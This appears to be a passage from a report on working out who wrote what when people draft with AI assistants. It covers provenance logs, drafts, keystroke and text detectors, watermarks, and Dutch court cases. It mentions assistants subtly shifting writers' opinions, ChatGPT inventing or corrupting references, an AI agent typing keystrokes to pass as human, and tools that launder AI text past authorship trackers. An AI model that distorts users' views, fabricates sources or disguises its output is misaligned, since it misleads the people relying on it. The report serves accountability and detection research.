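The experiment resembles a replay test with human participants. It shows that the system prompt was a cause, but it is less helpful for judging an individual student. Thirty of the 42 essays written with the biased chatbot recommended a stereotypical job, but at the no-AI rate about 19 would have done so anyway. The chatbot therefore accounts for roughly 11 extra essays, but a panel that had only one of the 30 essays couldn't tell whether the student would have written the same thing alone.

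An assistant can also change a text's meaning without biased instructions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), people wrote paragraphs on political issues, then edited a version by Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT until it reflected their opinion. Readers who didn't know which was which rated the AI-assisted versions as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident than the originals on a 100-point scale. Distortions appeared even when the model only had to improve or reword the writer's full paragraph.

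The three assistants mostly distorted the text in the same directions, so a monitor who used one as the reference model for another might wrongly clear the second of blame.

### Did warnings help?

Warning writers about the AI's influence mostly didn't help in the two studies that tried it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, and Dolan reports that neither warning reduced the shift in opinion. Röttger and colleagues made writers acknowledge pop-ups with messages such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". The pop-ups had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own.

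People may not connect a general warning with the sentence in front of them. *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, in Science News, reports that roughly three-quarters of those with AI help in the *Science Advances* study called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Neither study tested a more specific warning, such as one that a particular phrase may break fair housing law. A listing site shouldn't assume that a general disclaimer about AI mistakes has protected anyone, but a targeted alert might work better.

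### What it means to accept a suggestion

The log records that the model produced the phrase "ideal for a couple without children" and that the landlord pressed Tab to accept it. It is weaker evidence that the landlord wanted to exclude families, or even that they read the whole phrase.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them. Two said they came to trust the assistant after a few sentences and then pressed Tab without reading each suggestion in full. Others accepted points they hadn't thought of because they didn't disagree with them. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Participants generally felt in control because they could always change the text later. But in Röttger and colleagues' main study, writers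 edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of those edits were minor.

Accepting a suggestion is still some evidence of agreement, since Jakesch and colleagues found that people accepted more suggestions when the assistant probably shared their view. The experiments also mostly concerned questions on which reasonable people differ, and none tested whether people would accept wording they knew to be against the rules. The phrase "no children" is much harder to overlook than a slight change of emphasis, so these studies do little to excuse a landlord who read it and knew the law.

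A suggestion may also influence a writer who rejects it. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that when writers saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds of that topic appearing in the essay were about 4 times as high, and the odds of it appearing in text they had typed unaided were 1.65 times as high. Some of this association may reflect writers' influence on the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had begun, and Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work isn't strictly causal. But several of the people they interviewed described being influenced in this way, including one who rejected a suggestion and then wanted to put their own "spin" on it.

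The landlord might likewise ignore the suggestion "ideal for a couple without children" and type "would best suit a couple" two lines later. A monitor with only a log of accepted text would attribute that sentence entirely to the landlord. To spot the possible influence, the monitor would also need to know which suggestions the editor had displayed and when.

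## Recording who wrote what during drafting

Without a log of the suggestions the editor displayed, a monitor would have to rely on the landlord's memory of where a phrase came from.

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, ran the memory experiment that Xiao cites. They gave 184 people eight problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean. Participants came up with five short ideas per problem, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They alternated between working alone and using a chatbot at both stages, which produced all four combinations. About a week later they saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they hadn't written, and had to say whether they had used AI for the idea and for the sentence. The percentages are the researchers' model-based estimates:

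| Source of idea | Source of sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had written up an AI's idea in their own words, they were right less than half the time about whose idea it was, because they usually claimed it as their own. Their average confidence in these answers was still 80 out of 100, compared with 85 for work they had done entirely alone. They also falsely remembered working on about 39% of the sentences they had not seen before about problems they had tackled.

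In version C the landlord retyped the model's exclusion in shorter form, which resembles the combination that people remembered worst, so the landlord could sincerely confess to the model's idea. The landlord could also sincerely deny having the idea in version A, where the landlord supplied it and the model worded it. A landlord might remember a decision to exclude children better than a passing thought about plastic waste, but neither a confession nor a denial would be strong evidence.

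### What the log should contain

A log that is good enough for attribution needs at least these fields:

| Field | What to keep | Why a monitor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Author of each change | The person, the model or another program | To separate typing from inserted text |
| Time | When each event happened | To establish the order, and whether the person had time to read a draft |
| Model input | The system prompt, messages, pasted text and retrieved text, all in full | To run a replay test and see what the operator or a third party contributed |
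| Model and settings | The exact version and any settings that affect its output | To replay the same model |
| Model output | Every draft and suggestion, including rejected ones | To spot ideas that the person rejected and later retyped |
| Edits | The text before and after, and which words replaced which | To follow an idea through changes in wording |
| Pastes | The text and the page or program it came from | To find material from outside the conversation |

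The edits field needs more than snapshots of the document. Xiao points out that correcting a word leaves the same before-and-after text as deleting it and independently writing a replacement. In version C, snapshots alone would not show whether the landlord shortened the model's exclusion or deleted it and then thought of another.

Here is an **invented** log for version C:

| Entry | Time | Source | Event |
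|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:05 | Listing site | Sends the system prompt, which includes "speak to the ideal tenant" |
| 2 | 14:02:05 | Landlord | Requests an advert aimed at "quiet professionals" |
| 3 | 14:02:06 | Listing site | Adds two nearby listings to the input; neither mentions children |
| 4 | 14:02:11 | Model, with version and settings | Produces a draft with "not suitable for children" |
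| 5 | 14:03:02 | Landlord | Inserts the whole draft |
| 6 | 14:04:20 | Landlord | Selects "not suitable for children" and types "no children" over it |
| 7 | 14:04:41 | Landlord | Posts the advert |

The exclusion first appears in entry 4, and nobody had mentioned children before then. Entry 6 counts against the landlord, who must have noticed the phrase to shorten it. Shortening it is much stronger evidence of endorsement than pressing Tab would have been.

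Entry 1 introduces another possible cause. A monitor can't tell from the log whether the exclusion came from "quiet professionals", from "speak to the ideal tenant" or from the model's habits, but the log contains everything the monitor needs to replay the draft with each of these changed in turn.

### How existing tools handle a retyped idea

Several tools keep part of this record, and they would treat entry 6 differently.

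*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes HaLLMark, a research editor that links each prompt to the text it produced and highlights pasted AI text. If the writer rewrites that text, the highlight disappears and the words count as the writer's, unless the writer marks them as "AI-influenced". "No children" would therefore count as the landlord's. Writers can also edit the record, which suits a tool for preparing honest disclosures but makes the record poor evidence in a dispute.

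Rewriting can also distort the totals. In a study with 13 creative writers, AI-written text made up 13.66% of the average story in an ordinary chat-and-editor interface and 3.48% in HaLLMark, though the number of prompts barely changed. One writer said HaLLMark's display encouraged them to modify the AI's text, so part of the drop may come from writers rewording AI ideas. Hoque and colleagues note that the Authors Guild asks for no more than 5% AI-generated text without explaining how to measure it. By the study's measure, the average story exceeded that limit in the ordinary interface and met it in HaLLMark.

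Xiao's tool, Reactant, can trace an idea through rewording, but only when an AI does the rewording. The writer places an instruction such as "shorten" in the document. Reactant saves the exact request and the text before and after, and the AI submits a list of the words it added, deleted or transformed. Reactant checks that these changes turn the old text into the new one, but it can't check whether the AI is right that one phrase came from another.

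Reactant labels any change made between requests "unbound", whether the writer typed or pasted it, so entry 6 would have no recorded author. In the history of the introduction to Xiao's own paper, 23 of the 62 recorded states were unbound. Three colleagues have used Reactant for at least four months. One traced a puzzling passage to a student's vague instruction, which had also led the AI to change another file. Xiao hasn't compared Reactant with ordinary version histories in a formal study.

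Humanly, a writing workspace described in *HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), would probably record entry 6 best. It logs 27 kinds of activity, including deletions, pastes, AI insertions and leaving the window, so a replay would show the landlord removing one phrase and typing the other. In a survey, the 30 people who reviewed the evidence rated it 4.34 out of 5 for usability and 4.36 for fairness and trust. But they saw fixed screenshots, and the survey didn't test whether they could work out who had written what.

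Readers may not watch the replay if a summary looks conclusive. Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a test of Grammarly Authorship, which tracks typing and pasting in Google Docs and Word. The report on an honestly written post was accurate. It classed 95% of the text as human-written, 2% as copied from a cited article and 3% as from an unknown source, which was a sentence the writer had pasted from another editor. Grammarly Authorship also recognised text pasted straight from ChatGPT.

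The writer then generated an essay with Google's Gemini and ran it through Grammarly's "Humanize" feature. The report's headline was "75% Typed by a Human", but its small print listed 0% as typed and 75% as rephrased with Grammarly's AI. Anyone who checked the replay and the writing time, which was a minute or two at most, would have seen that the headline was wrong. Grammarly's owner said later that month that it was changing the display.

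### Can a log prevent the violation?

A record can also help before publication. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, an editor that shows each AI suggestion in the document for the writer to accept or dismiss. InkSync warns the writer when a suggestion adds new information and offers searches to verify it. A separate audit view highlights any remaining AI text.

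Laban and colleagues tested this with 35 people customising travel emails, and made the chatbot suggest false facts about half the time. Participants kept out 23.4% of the inaccurate suggestions without the warnings and searches, and 43.5% with them. When a second person also audited the document, the two together prevented or detected 73%.

These warnings seem to have worked better than the general disclaimers in the experiments on biased assistants, perhaps because each was attached to a particular edit. InkSync would probably flag "not suitable for children" as new information. The landlord might still not recognise a legal problem, since it is easier to confirm with a web search that a zoo has closed than that a phrase is unlawful.

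### Making changes to a log detectable

A log is weak evidence if someone with a stake in the outcome can rewrite it undetected. The usual protection starts with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from data. Changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same hash.

To protect the order of the entries as well, a log can chain them:

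link n = hash(hash of entry n, link n − 1)

If someone deletes the exclusion from the model's draft in entry 4, links 4 through 7 all change. Anyone who kept the original link 7 can recalculate the chain and see that the new link 7 doesn't match.

Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every link, though, and a person without the original link 7 wouldn't notice. A digital signature makes this harder. The platform signs the final link with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can use that key to forge a new one. Humanly signs selected fields of its certificates this way, so a landlord who altered one of those fields would be caught.

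This doesn't protect the landlord from the platform. The listing site wrote the system prompt, so it might want to change entry 1, and it could sign the altered log. The site should therefore send link 7 to the landlord or an independent party when the advert goes live. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detecting AI text, cautions that a valid signature doesn't establish that a recorded history is true or complete. If the site logs a false system prompt from the start, the chain will preserve the false version.

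### What a perfect log still misses

The log covers only the workspace. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a writer can read AI text on a phone and type or dictate it. Humanly records that the writer left the window but not where they went. The landlord's request could also have come from another chatbot, and the bound on transcript-based scores implies that no analysis of the log alone can rule this out.

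An AI agent can even operate the editor, so that its text is entered as keystrokes. Humanly has a detector for this, based on typing rhythm and editing behaviour. In a test, it flagged 17 of 20 sessions by an agent and none of 17 by people. That is promising, but a detector that wrongly flagged 10% of honest writers would still have about a one in six chance of flagging none of 17.

A log also can't show what the writer understood. The landlord in version C clearly read the exclusion but may not have known that it was unlawful. *Who Wrote This?* lists oral explanation as one way to supplement written records. A conversation could show whether a student understands an essay. It could perhaps also show whether a landlord knows the rule, but by then the landlord will have had time to look it up.

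### Surveillance and the honest writer

The data that helps a monitor most is also the most intrusive. According to Grammarly's *About Authorship*, the tool collects text that the writer deleted, the names of sites they pasted from and their prompts to AI tools. A reader of a shared report can see all of this in the replay unless the writer leaves the replay out. The replay could therefore show an angry sentence about a teacher that a student typed and then deleted.

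Being recorded can also change how people write. Some people who tried Humanly as writers were uneasy about the detailed recording. The writers' average score for accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety was 3.73 out of 5, the lowest of the three roles. Two of the HaLLMark writers worried that such a tool could make people nervous about overusing AI, and another didn't want readers to reduce their work to a percentage. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that publishers might police writers with a tool built to support them.

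Mistakes in the log affect honest people too. In *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta*, Mills found that the tool wrongly labelled dictated text as pasted, a serious flaw for anyone who can't easily type. Grammarly says that the tracker can miss very fast typing, and that if a writer switches devices, their earlier work is marked "unknown".

The main reply is that the same people may be worse off without a log, because a student accused of using AI then has to argue about the style of a finished essay. The writer at Plagiarism Today found the "Humanize" problem but would still turn tracking on for every assignment as an honest student. Tracking in Google Docs and Word is off by default, and Grammarly keeps the data on the writer's device until they open a report. This gives writers real control, but they have less of it once most of a class shares reports and a missing one starts to look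 suspicious.

Keeping less data can harm the people it is meant to protect. Clearing Google Docs browsing data also erases the Authorship record, and Grammarly keeps a shared report for 12 months at most. A tenant has two years to sue under the Fair Housing Act, so a landlord's best evidence could be gone before the tenant sues.

In a chained log, each link uses the hash of an entry and not the entry itself, so the landlord could reveal entries 1 to 6 in full and only the hashes of other, private entries. The monitor could still verify the chain and would know how many entries were hidden. The software should add random characters to each entry before hashing it, or someone could guess a short entry and check the guess against the hash. The monitor might still need to see a hidden entry, so someone independent should decide which hidden entries are relevant.

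Zhu and colleagues argue that writers should know what a tool logs, who can see the logs and how long they are kept, and that institutions need rules for consent and appeals.

### Duties to keep records or mark text

Some police forces already have a legal duty to keep drafts. California's SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires officers to disclose when they used AI to help write an official report (Vince, 2025, *New Calif. Law Outlines New AI Police Reporting Guidelines*). According to a summary by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, the agency must also keep the first AI draft for as long as the report itself, along with an audit trail that identifies both the person who used the AI and the footage behind the report.

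EFF, a digital-rights group that supported the bill, expects the first draft to let judges and defence lawyers see which parts the officer wrote and which the AI wrote. Comparing the first draft with the final report would show this if the officer asked for one draft and edited it by hand. If the AI also supplied later revisions, someone comparing the two would wrongly attribute those revisions to the officer. An earlier version of the bill, posted on LegiPlex, would have avoided this by requiring a record of every change and who made it.

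European law concentrates on marking AI text. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires clear labels on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (IDPC, 2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's marking and labelling rules.

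According to the law firm Freshfields, the final code calls for a watermark, a hidden signal in the wording, in free-form text of more than 200 tokens. It also requires metadata to carry a digital signature and a time stamp, while internal logging is optional. Another firm, PLMJ, notes that the code describes logging as better suited to text than fingerprinting, which matches content against stored copies. PLMJ adds that, under the code, neither method meets the Act's requirements without other measures.

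A 120-word property advert is roughly 160 tokens, so it wouldn't need a watermark under the code. A watermark wouldn't help assign blame for the violation anyway, because a model worded the exclusion in both versions A and B.

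## Reasoning from drafts and edit histories

Most people who write with a model don't use a tool that tracks where their words come from. They may still have old versions of the document, such as email attachments, copies sent to a supervisor, or the version history that many word processors save automatically. An investigator can often use these to work out when a passage first appeared, and sometimes how it got there.

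### Dating a passage from saved versions

Suppose the landlord in version C pasted the model's draft into a word processor and edited it there, and the only surviving evidence is three automatic saves (**invented**, like the log):

| Saved at | Wording about tenants |
|---|---|
| 14:02 | None; the page is blank |
| 14:03 | "quiet professionals", "not suitable for children" |
| 14:04 | "quiet professionals", "no children" |

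An investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Collect every version, and check each date against something the writer couldn't have changed, such as the copy in a recipient's inbox.
2. Align the versions. Comparison software finds the stretches of text that two versions share and treats the rest as insertions or deletions. It may treat a paragraph that someone moved as both, so a person should check the result.
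3. Search backwards for the idea as well as the words. A search for "no children" finds it only at 14:04, but the exclusion was already there at 14:03.
4. Find the last version without the idea and the first version with it. The idea entered the document between the two.
5. See what else changed in that interval.

Here the whole 120-word advert appeared within a minute. Few people can type that fast, so the landlord almost certainly pasted the text, which could have come from a chatbot or from last year's advert.

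The time between saves limits what the investigator can learn. Without the 14:03 save, "no children" would seem to have been added with everything else, and the investigator could not tell version C from A or B.

### CoAuthor and the finer record

Researchers were collecting much more detailed records before ChatGPT existed. *CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) recorded 63 people writing 830 stories and 615 essays with GPT-3. Writers pressed Tab to get five suggestions. The editor logged the time and source (person or system) of every insertion, deletion and cursor movement, and of every suggestion accepted or dismissed. On average, the writers accepted a suggestion 72.3% of the time and wrote 72.6% of the final text themselves.

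Lee and colleagues also used the record to trace ideas from the model into the writers' own sentences. In the stories, 13% of accepted suggestions introduced a new name, and writers reused 20% of those names later. In one story, GPT-3 introduced a "Dr. John", and the writer then worked the doctor's vacation into the plot. Writers probably borrowed more than this count shows, because most ideas don't involve a new name.

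Few investigators will have a record this detailed. But because CoAuthor includes the source of every insertion, researchers can hide that information and test how much of it they can recover from timing and text size alone.

### Composing or copying?

People who compose text tend to pause, go back and revise, while people who copy it type more steadily. *Detecting contract cheating using learning analytics* (2019) used typing bursts and writing speed to distinguish free writing from transcription, when the concern was students submitting work that someone else had written. *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (2025) describes a later experiment that distinguished transcribed essays from authentic ones with 99% accuracy, although it didn't explicitly test AI-written text.

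*Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) compared the real CoAuthor sessions with 400 simulated ones in which a writer pasted in 90–98% of the document and then edited it lightly. The classifier used only features such as the largest burst of text and the frequency of pauses. It detected the simulated pasting almost perfectly (an F1 of 0.998) and wrongly flagged one of 1,447 real sessions. On programming data recorded as snapshots every 15 to 45 seconds, it wrongly flagged one of 219. This suggests that ordinary automatic saves could be enough to detect wholesale pasting.

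A simpler rule flagged any session with a burst of more than 511 characters. It caught 97% of the simulated pasting but also flagged 1.7% of the real sessions. In a course with 300 honest students, it would flag about five.

Ordinary AI help was much harder to detect. The classifier's F1 was 0.61 for sessions with little or no AI text, because it often confused them with sessions that had more. Accepted suggestions averaged 68 characters and writers' own bursts of typing averaged 36, but the ranges overlapped heavily. Light editing wasn't a reliable sign of pasting either, since writers deleted only 7.2% of the AI's characters and 9.6% of their own.

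The near-perfect result depends on the simulation, because Davalos and Zhang specified what pasting would look like and their classifier then detected it. The real sessions were also short tasks by paid writers, who had little reason to do the innocent things that look like pasting, such as drafting in another editor, dictating, returning to work done offline or inserting an instructor's template. Davalos and Zhang conclude that a flag can start a conversation with a student but can't support a finding of misconduct.

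A writer can also avoid the large burst by retyping the AI's text. Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, disabled copy and paste and had students answer questions first on their own and then with ChatGPT. Some retyped its answers, while others reworded them as they typed. One of the better detectors got these results:

| Use of ChatGPT's answer | F1 | The two error rates |
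|---|---|---|
| Retyped | 90.9% | 4.0% and 12.2% |
| Reworded | 76.4% | 15.9% and 26.3% |

Each pair of error rates consists of the false positive rate, which is the share of honest samples the detector wrongly flagged, and the share of copied samples it missed. The paper defines them in opposite ways in different places, so it is unclear which is which. This matters little for a second detector, whose two rates on reworded text were 17.5% and 17.4%. Under either definition, it wrongly flagged about one honest sample in six.

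The detectors also transferred poorly to new data. When Mehta, Kumar and colleagues trained the first one on two older keystroke collections and tested it on their own students, its error rates were 94.9% and 1.0%, so it put nearly every sample in the same class. A university would need to test such a detector on its own students before using it.

Even a perfect detector would show only that someone copied the text. That may be enough to enforce a rule against AI help, but not to decide who introduced an unlawful phrase.

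### The Groningen thesis

A marketing student at the University of Groningen submitted the final version of his master's thesis on 16 June 2025, and its reference list included sources that didn't exist. He admitted this, but said ChatGPT had corrupted the list when he asked it at the very end to check the sources and tidy up. His faculty's examination board found that he had committed fraud. It cancelled his results for the course, excluded him from it for a year and told him he could no longer graduate with honours.

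The student appealed to the university's examination appeals board, the College van beroep voor de examens. The board accepted that the examiners had to prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt, and ruled on 31 March 2026 that they had. It gave two main reasons. The examiners had named several sources in the main text that they said didn't exist, and the student hadn't disputed these examples. The board had also compared the final thesis with the version he submitted on 2 June and found incorrect use of sources in the earlier version too, so it rejected his claim that the error arose at the last moment.

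On 12 August 2026 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, annulled the decision (case 202601424/1/A2). According to OOG Groningen's *AI maakt zooitje van scriptie RUG-student* (2026), the examiners had marked 11 references as wrong. Eight matched real sources in an earlier version of the list, and the court traced the other three to real articles. The student's supervisor had emailed him one of the articles.

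Linthorst (2026), in *AI in scriptie is niet altijd fraude, oordeelt hoogste onderwijsrechter*, reports that the court found the three disputed sources with a simple search, each by the named author and from the right year. Dutch judges rarely do such research themselves, but the court thought the university should have done it, given the student's explanation. The university now has to grade the thesis, though the examiner can take the student's carelessness into account.

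The appeals board compared the two versions wrongly, treating any faulty sourcing in the 2 June version as evidence about the faults in the 16 June version. Its ruling doesn't identify the earlier mistakes or establish that they were the same ones. A draft could have had a few wrong citations on 2 June and still have lost eight good references when ChatGPT tidied the list. The board should have traced each of the 11 references back separately.

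The argument about the main text had a different flaw. Linthorst explains that three citations in the text had no matching entry in the reference list, so the university concluded that AI must have invented them too. But the student had already said that ChatGPT had corrupted the list, and a corrupted list can easily be missing real sources. The university needed to check the citations against something independent, such as a library catalogue, instead of the list.

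In the appeals board's defence, it had examples that the student apparently hadn't challenged, though he was in a good position to say that the sources were real. The examiners also argued that they grade only the final version. That is a reasonable rule for grading, but a draft can still be relevant to how an error arose.

### How far a draft should move a panel

A panel can judge a piece of evidence by asking how likely it would be under each of two explanations. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the evidence should multiply the odds between them. If the ratio is near 1, the evidence should barely change the odds, however suspicious it looks.

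The table applies this to a case like Groningen, with **invented** probabilities:

| Evidence | If the model corrupted the list at the end | If the student had relied on invented sources | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier list has the real versions of most of the bad references | 90% | 10% | 9 in the student's favour |
| An earlier draft has some sourcing mistakes | 60% | 90% | 1.5 against |
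| An earlier draft has the same invented references | 5% | 90% | 18 against |
| No earlier draft survives | 30% | 40% | 1.3 against |

The exact numbers matter less than the gap between the two middle rows. The appeals board had evidence of "some sourcing mistakes" but treated it as evidence of "the same invented references". Many honest drafts contain sourcing mistakes, so finding them shouldn't change the odds much.

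If the earlier draft contained the same invented references, it would refute the student's account of when the damage happened, but it wouldn't completely rule out his explanation. He might have used ChatGPT on the list more than once and remembered only the last time, so the panel would still have to ask whether an earlier tidying could have caused the damage.

A clean earlier list is good evidence that the error came later, but it doesn't by itself show that the model made it, because the student could have changed the references by hand. That seems unlikely in the Groningen case, since a student faking extra reading would probably add new sources and leave the eight real ones alone. A panel with the earlier list could also run a replay test by asking ChatGPT to tidy the list many times and counting how often it invents sources. If it often did, and the student had asked only for tidying,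 the invented sources would count as volunteered.

The clean list also has to be genuine. A student could write one after the accusation and call it an old draft, so a copy the university already holds is more convincing than a file from the student's laptop. The supervisor's email was useful because the student couldn't have created it afterwards.

### Rotterdam and Maastricht

The Council of State ruled against two other students that summer, using the same standard of proof. In the Rotterdam case (202601619/1/A2), a student at Erasmus University used ChatGPT to compile the reference lists for two assignments because she was short of time, and it made up some of the sources. Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* reports that she considered the main text accurate. The court answered that the list was a "full-fledged component" of the work.

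An earlier draft probably couldn't have helped her, because she had asked the model to produce the whole list of sources. She presumably wanted real ones, so the model may have invented material without being asked, as it may have for the Groningen student. But the Groningen student had started with a list of real sources, which the model then damaged, and the court's distinction rested on whether the student had made the original list.

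She had also broken her programme's rule that students could use AI only if they stated their prompts and what they had used from the answers. She submitted no statement for the first assignment and an incomplete one for the second, so she would have broken this rule even if every source had been real. According to Linthorst, the Groningen case didn't address whether the student was allowed to use AI on his list, so other students shouldn't read the ruling as permission.

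The Maastricht case (202601147/1/A2) is harder. A European Law student denied using AI, but three of her four weekly literature reviews had errors in years, titles, page numbers and journal names. She said that lack of time and a poor internet connection had forced her to rely on memory and incomplete notes, and that dyslexia and other difficulties made reading and writing harder. She submitted the notes, but the court couldn't find the reviews' errors in them. According to Cursor, there was no conclusive evidence, but the court considered fraud the best explanation.

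The notes did count against her. If she had copied the errors from them, they should have contained those errors, just as the Groningen student's earlier list should have contained the real sources, and did. But she had also said that she worked from memory, and a detail she misremembered wouldn't appear in incomplete notes, so the notes contradicted only part of her explanation. The court might reasonably have doubted the rest, since someone who can't remember a page number would usually leave it out or look it up later.

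The best explanation may still not be proven beyond reasonable doubt. If a panel thinks fraud is 60% likely and an honest mistake 40% likely, fraud is the better explanation, but substantial doubt remains. To meet the higher standard, the panel has to find the honest explanation implausible in itself, not just less likely than fraud.

If the Maastricht student had kept no notes, the court would have had less to test her explanation against. Missing drafts prove little, because people who write in one sitting or save over the same file won't have any, whether or not they used AI. They matter more when a copy should exist elsewhere. If a student claims to have emailed a draft to a supervisor who never received it, the panel can check whether it was sent, and has good reason to doubt the student if it wasn't.

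## Detecting machine-written passages in a finished text

When no logs or drafts survive, a monitor may run the finished text through a detector, a program that estimates whether a person or a model wrote it. The best detectors are now very accurate on texts written entirely by one or the other. They are less accurate on co-written texts, and even a perfect detector would identify only who worded a passage.

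### How detectors work

Likelihood methods use surprisal, a measure of how improbable each word is in context. Models mostly choose probable words, so machine text tends to have low surprisal when another model scores it. The simplest detectors flag any text whose average surprisal falls below a threshold. Others make many small changes to the text and score each version, because almost any change to a model's own wording makes it less probable, while changes to human wording can make it more or less probable. These methods need no training examples, but they can mistake plain human prose, such as property adverts, for machine text because it is predictable too.

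Classifiers can learn to tell human text from AI text by training on examples. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, gave a simple classifier 14 measurements of each text, such as average sentence length and the share of punctuation. It was 92% accurate, largely because the AI texts had a more varied vocabulary. Accuracy was only 79% for GPT-OSS 120B, one of the eight models they used.

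Commercial detectors such as Pangram use neural networks that learn their own patterns. According to the research group Epoch AI, Pangram's developers rely on "hard-negative mining", which means collecting human texts that the network mislabels as machine-written and training it on more like them. Pangram labels a long document in sections, merges neighbouring sections with similar labels and shifts the scores to make false positives less likely. The network needs updating as new models appear. When Pangram released version 3.3, it acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human.

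General-purpose models can now detect machine-written text with only a prompt. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested them on 36,427 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram 4.1 also caught 97% and wrongly flagged none. (One of the researchers works at Pangram.) The general-purpose models also give reasons, which a panel can check, but some of the reasons are bad. When Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning used a date in a text as proof that the text predated language models, its accuracy on texts with human ideas in AI wording fell from 80% to 35%.

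Some of these models can identify which company's AI wrote a text. Opus 5.5 identified the right developer for 98% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but only 20% of texts by models from eight other companies. This could help if a landlord denies pasting from an outside chatbot. It wouldn't be enough for a replay test, which requires the exact version, because Opus 5.5 identified that only 6% of the time.

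Watermarking changes how the model writes in the first place. In a common scheme, a secret key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before each new word, and the model slightly favours green words. Readers won't notice, but anyone with the key can count them. Other text should be about half green, so for T tokens of which G are green, the test is

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

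where z is the number of standard deviations above what chance would produce. If 110 of an advert's 160 tokens are green, z is 30 / 6.3, or about 4.7, which would happen by chance roughly once in a million texts. But "No children" is only two or three tokens. Even if all of them are green, chance alone would produce that at least one time in eight. A watermark can therefore identify a whole advert as machine-written without showing who worded the phrase that breaks the law. It also works only if the developer added one, and rewording weakens it.

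### Finding the boundary between writers

In the simplest mixed text, a person writes the opening and a model continues, so there is only one boundary. A detector can score every possible split and choose the one where the text before it looks most human and the text after it looks most machine-like.

Real co-written text rarely has only one boundary between human and AI passages. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, had 99 people write with and without the help of five models, and logged every edit and prompt. The 362 texts they kept averaged about 460 words and 23 switches between human and AI wording. When the researchers simplified each text to five boundaries, the best of the eight detectors they tried had an F1 of 67%. Most of the others labelled nearly everything as AI, which is enough to score about 61%.

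Some mixed text has no boundary between human-written and machine-written passages. If a landlord writes a paragraph and a model paraphrases it, both have contributed to every sentence.

### Labelling words and sentences

Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HACo-Det*, tried to label each word as human or AI. They took 11,200 human texts, averaging about 3,900 words, and had models paraphrase selected passages. They counted each word in a paraphrase as the AI's unless it also appeared in the original passage.

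The best detector, a trained classifier built on a small language model called DeBERTa, had an F1 of 83% on words and 97% on sentences, compared with 43% and 50% for guessing. The likelihood methods did little or no better than guessing, probably because the surprisal of one word is too noisy. DeBERTa held up fairly well on unfamiliar material:

| Tested on | F1 on words | F1 on sentences |
|---|---|---|
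| Familiar types of text and models | 83% | 97% |
| A type of text not in its training | 78–83% | 90–96% |
| A model not in its training | 77–85% | 93–98% |

However, the detector transferred poorly to a dataset that other researchers had built with a different editing procedure, and real writers edit in many different ways. It also did worse when it had less of the surrounding text, so it may be less accurate on a 120-word advert.

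The labelling rule is reasonable for measuring how much wording has changed, but it gives odd results for a violation. In version A, where the model changed "no kids" to "No children", the rule would label "no" as the landlord's and "children" as the model's.

### Estimating how heavily AI edited a text

Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, don't try to assign words to anyone. Their detector, on which Pangram's more recent versions build, estimates how far AI has moved a text from its human original. To train it, they had three models edit human texts using a collection of 303 instructions, and measured the distance between each original and its edited version. One of their measures turns both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and calculates

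distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Identical texts have a distance of 0. The detector then learned to predict the distance using only the edited version, since a monitor wouldn't have the original.

When Thai and colleagues used the scores to sort texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, the average F1 was 90%. It fell to 87% on emails, which weren't in the training data, and to 85% on text from an unfamiliar model. The detector also seems to respond to AI editing specifically, rather than to editing in general. AI edits raised the scores of human texts by 0.38 on average but barely changed those of AI texts. When people edited AI texts, the score fell in 89% of cases.

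A text can score high even if AI added no ideas. Thai and colleagues ran nine of Grammarly's built-in commands on human texts, and "Summarize this" produced some of the highest scores, although a good summary adds nothing new. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest. Conversely, if a model corrected an advert's spelling and added "no children", the overall score could stay low.

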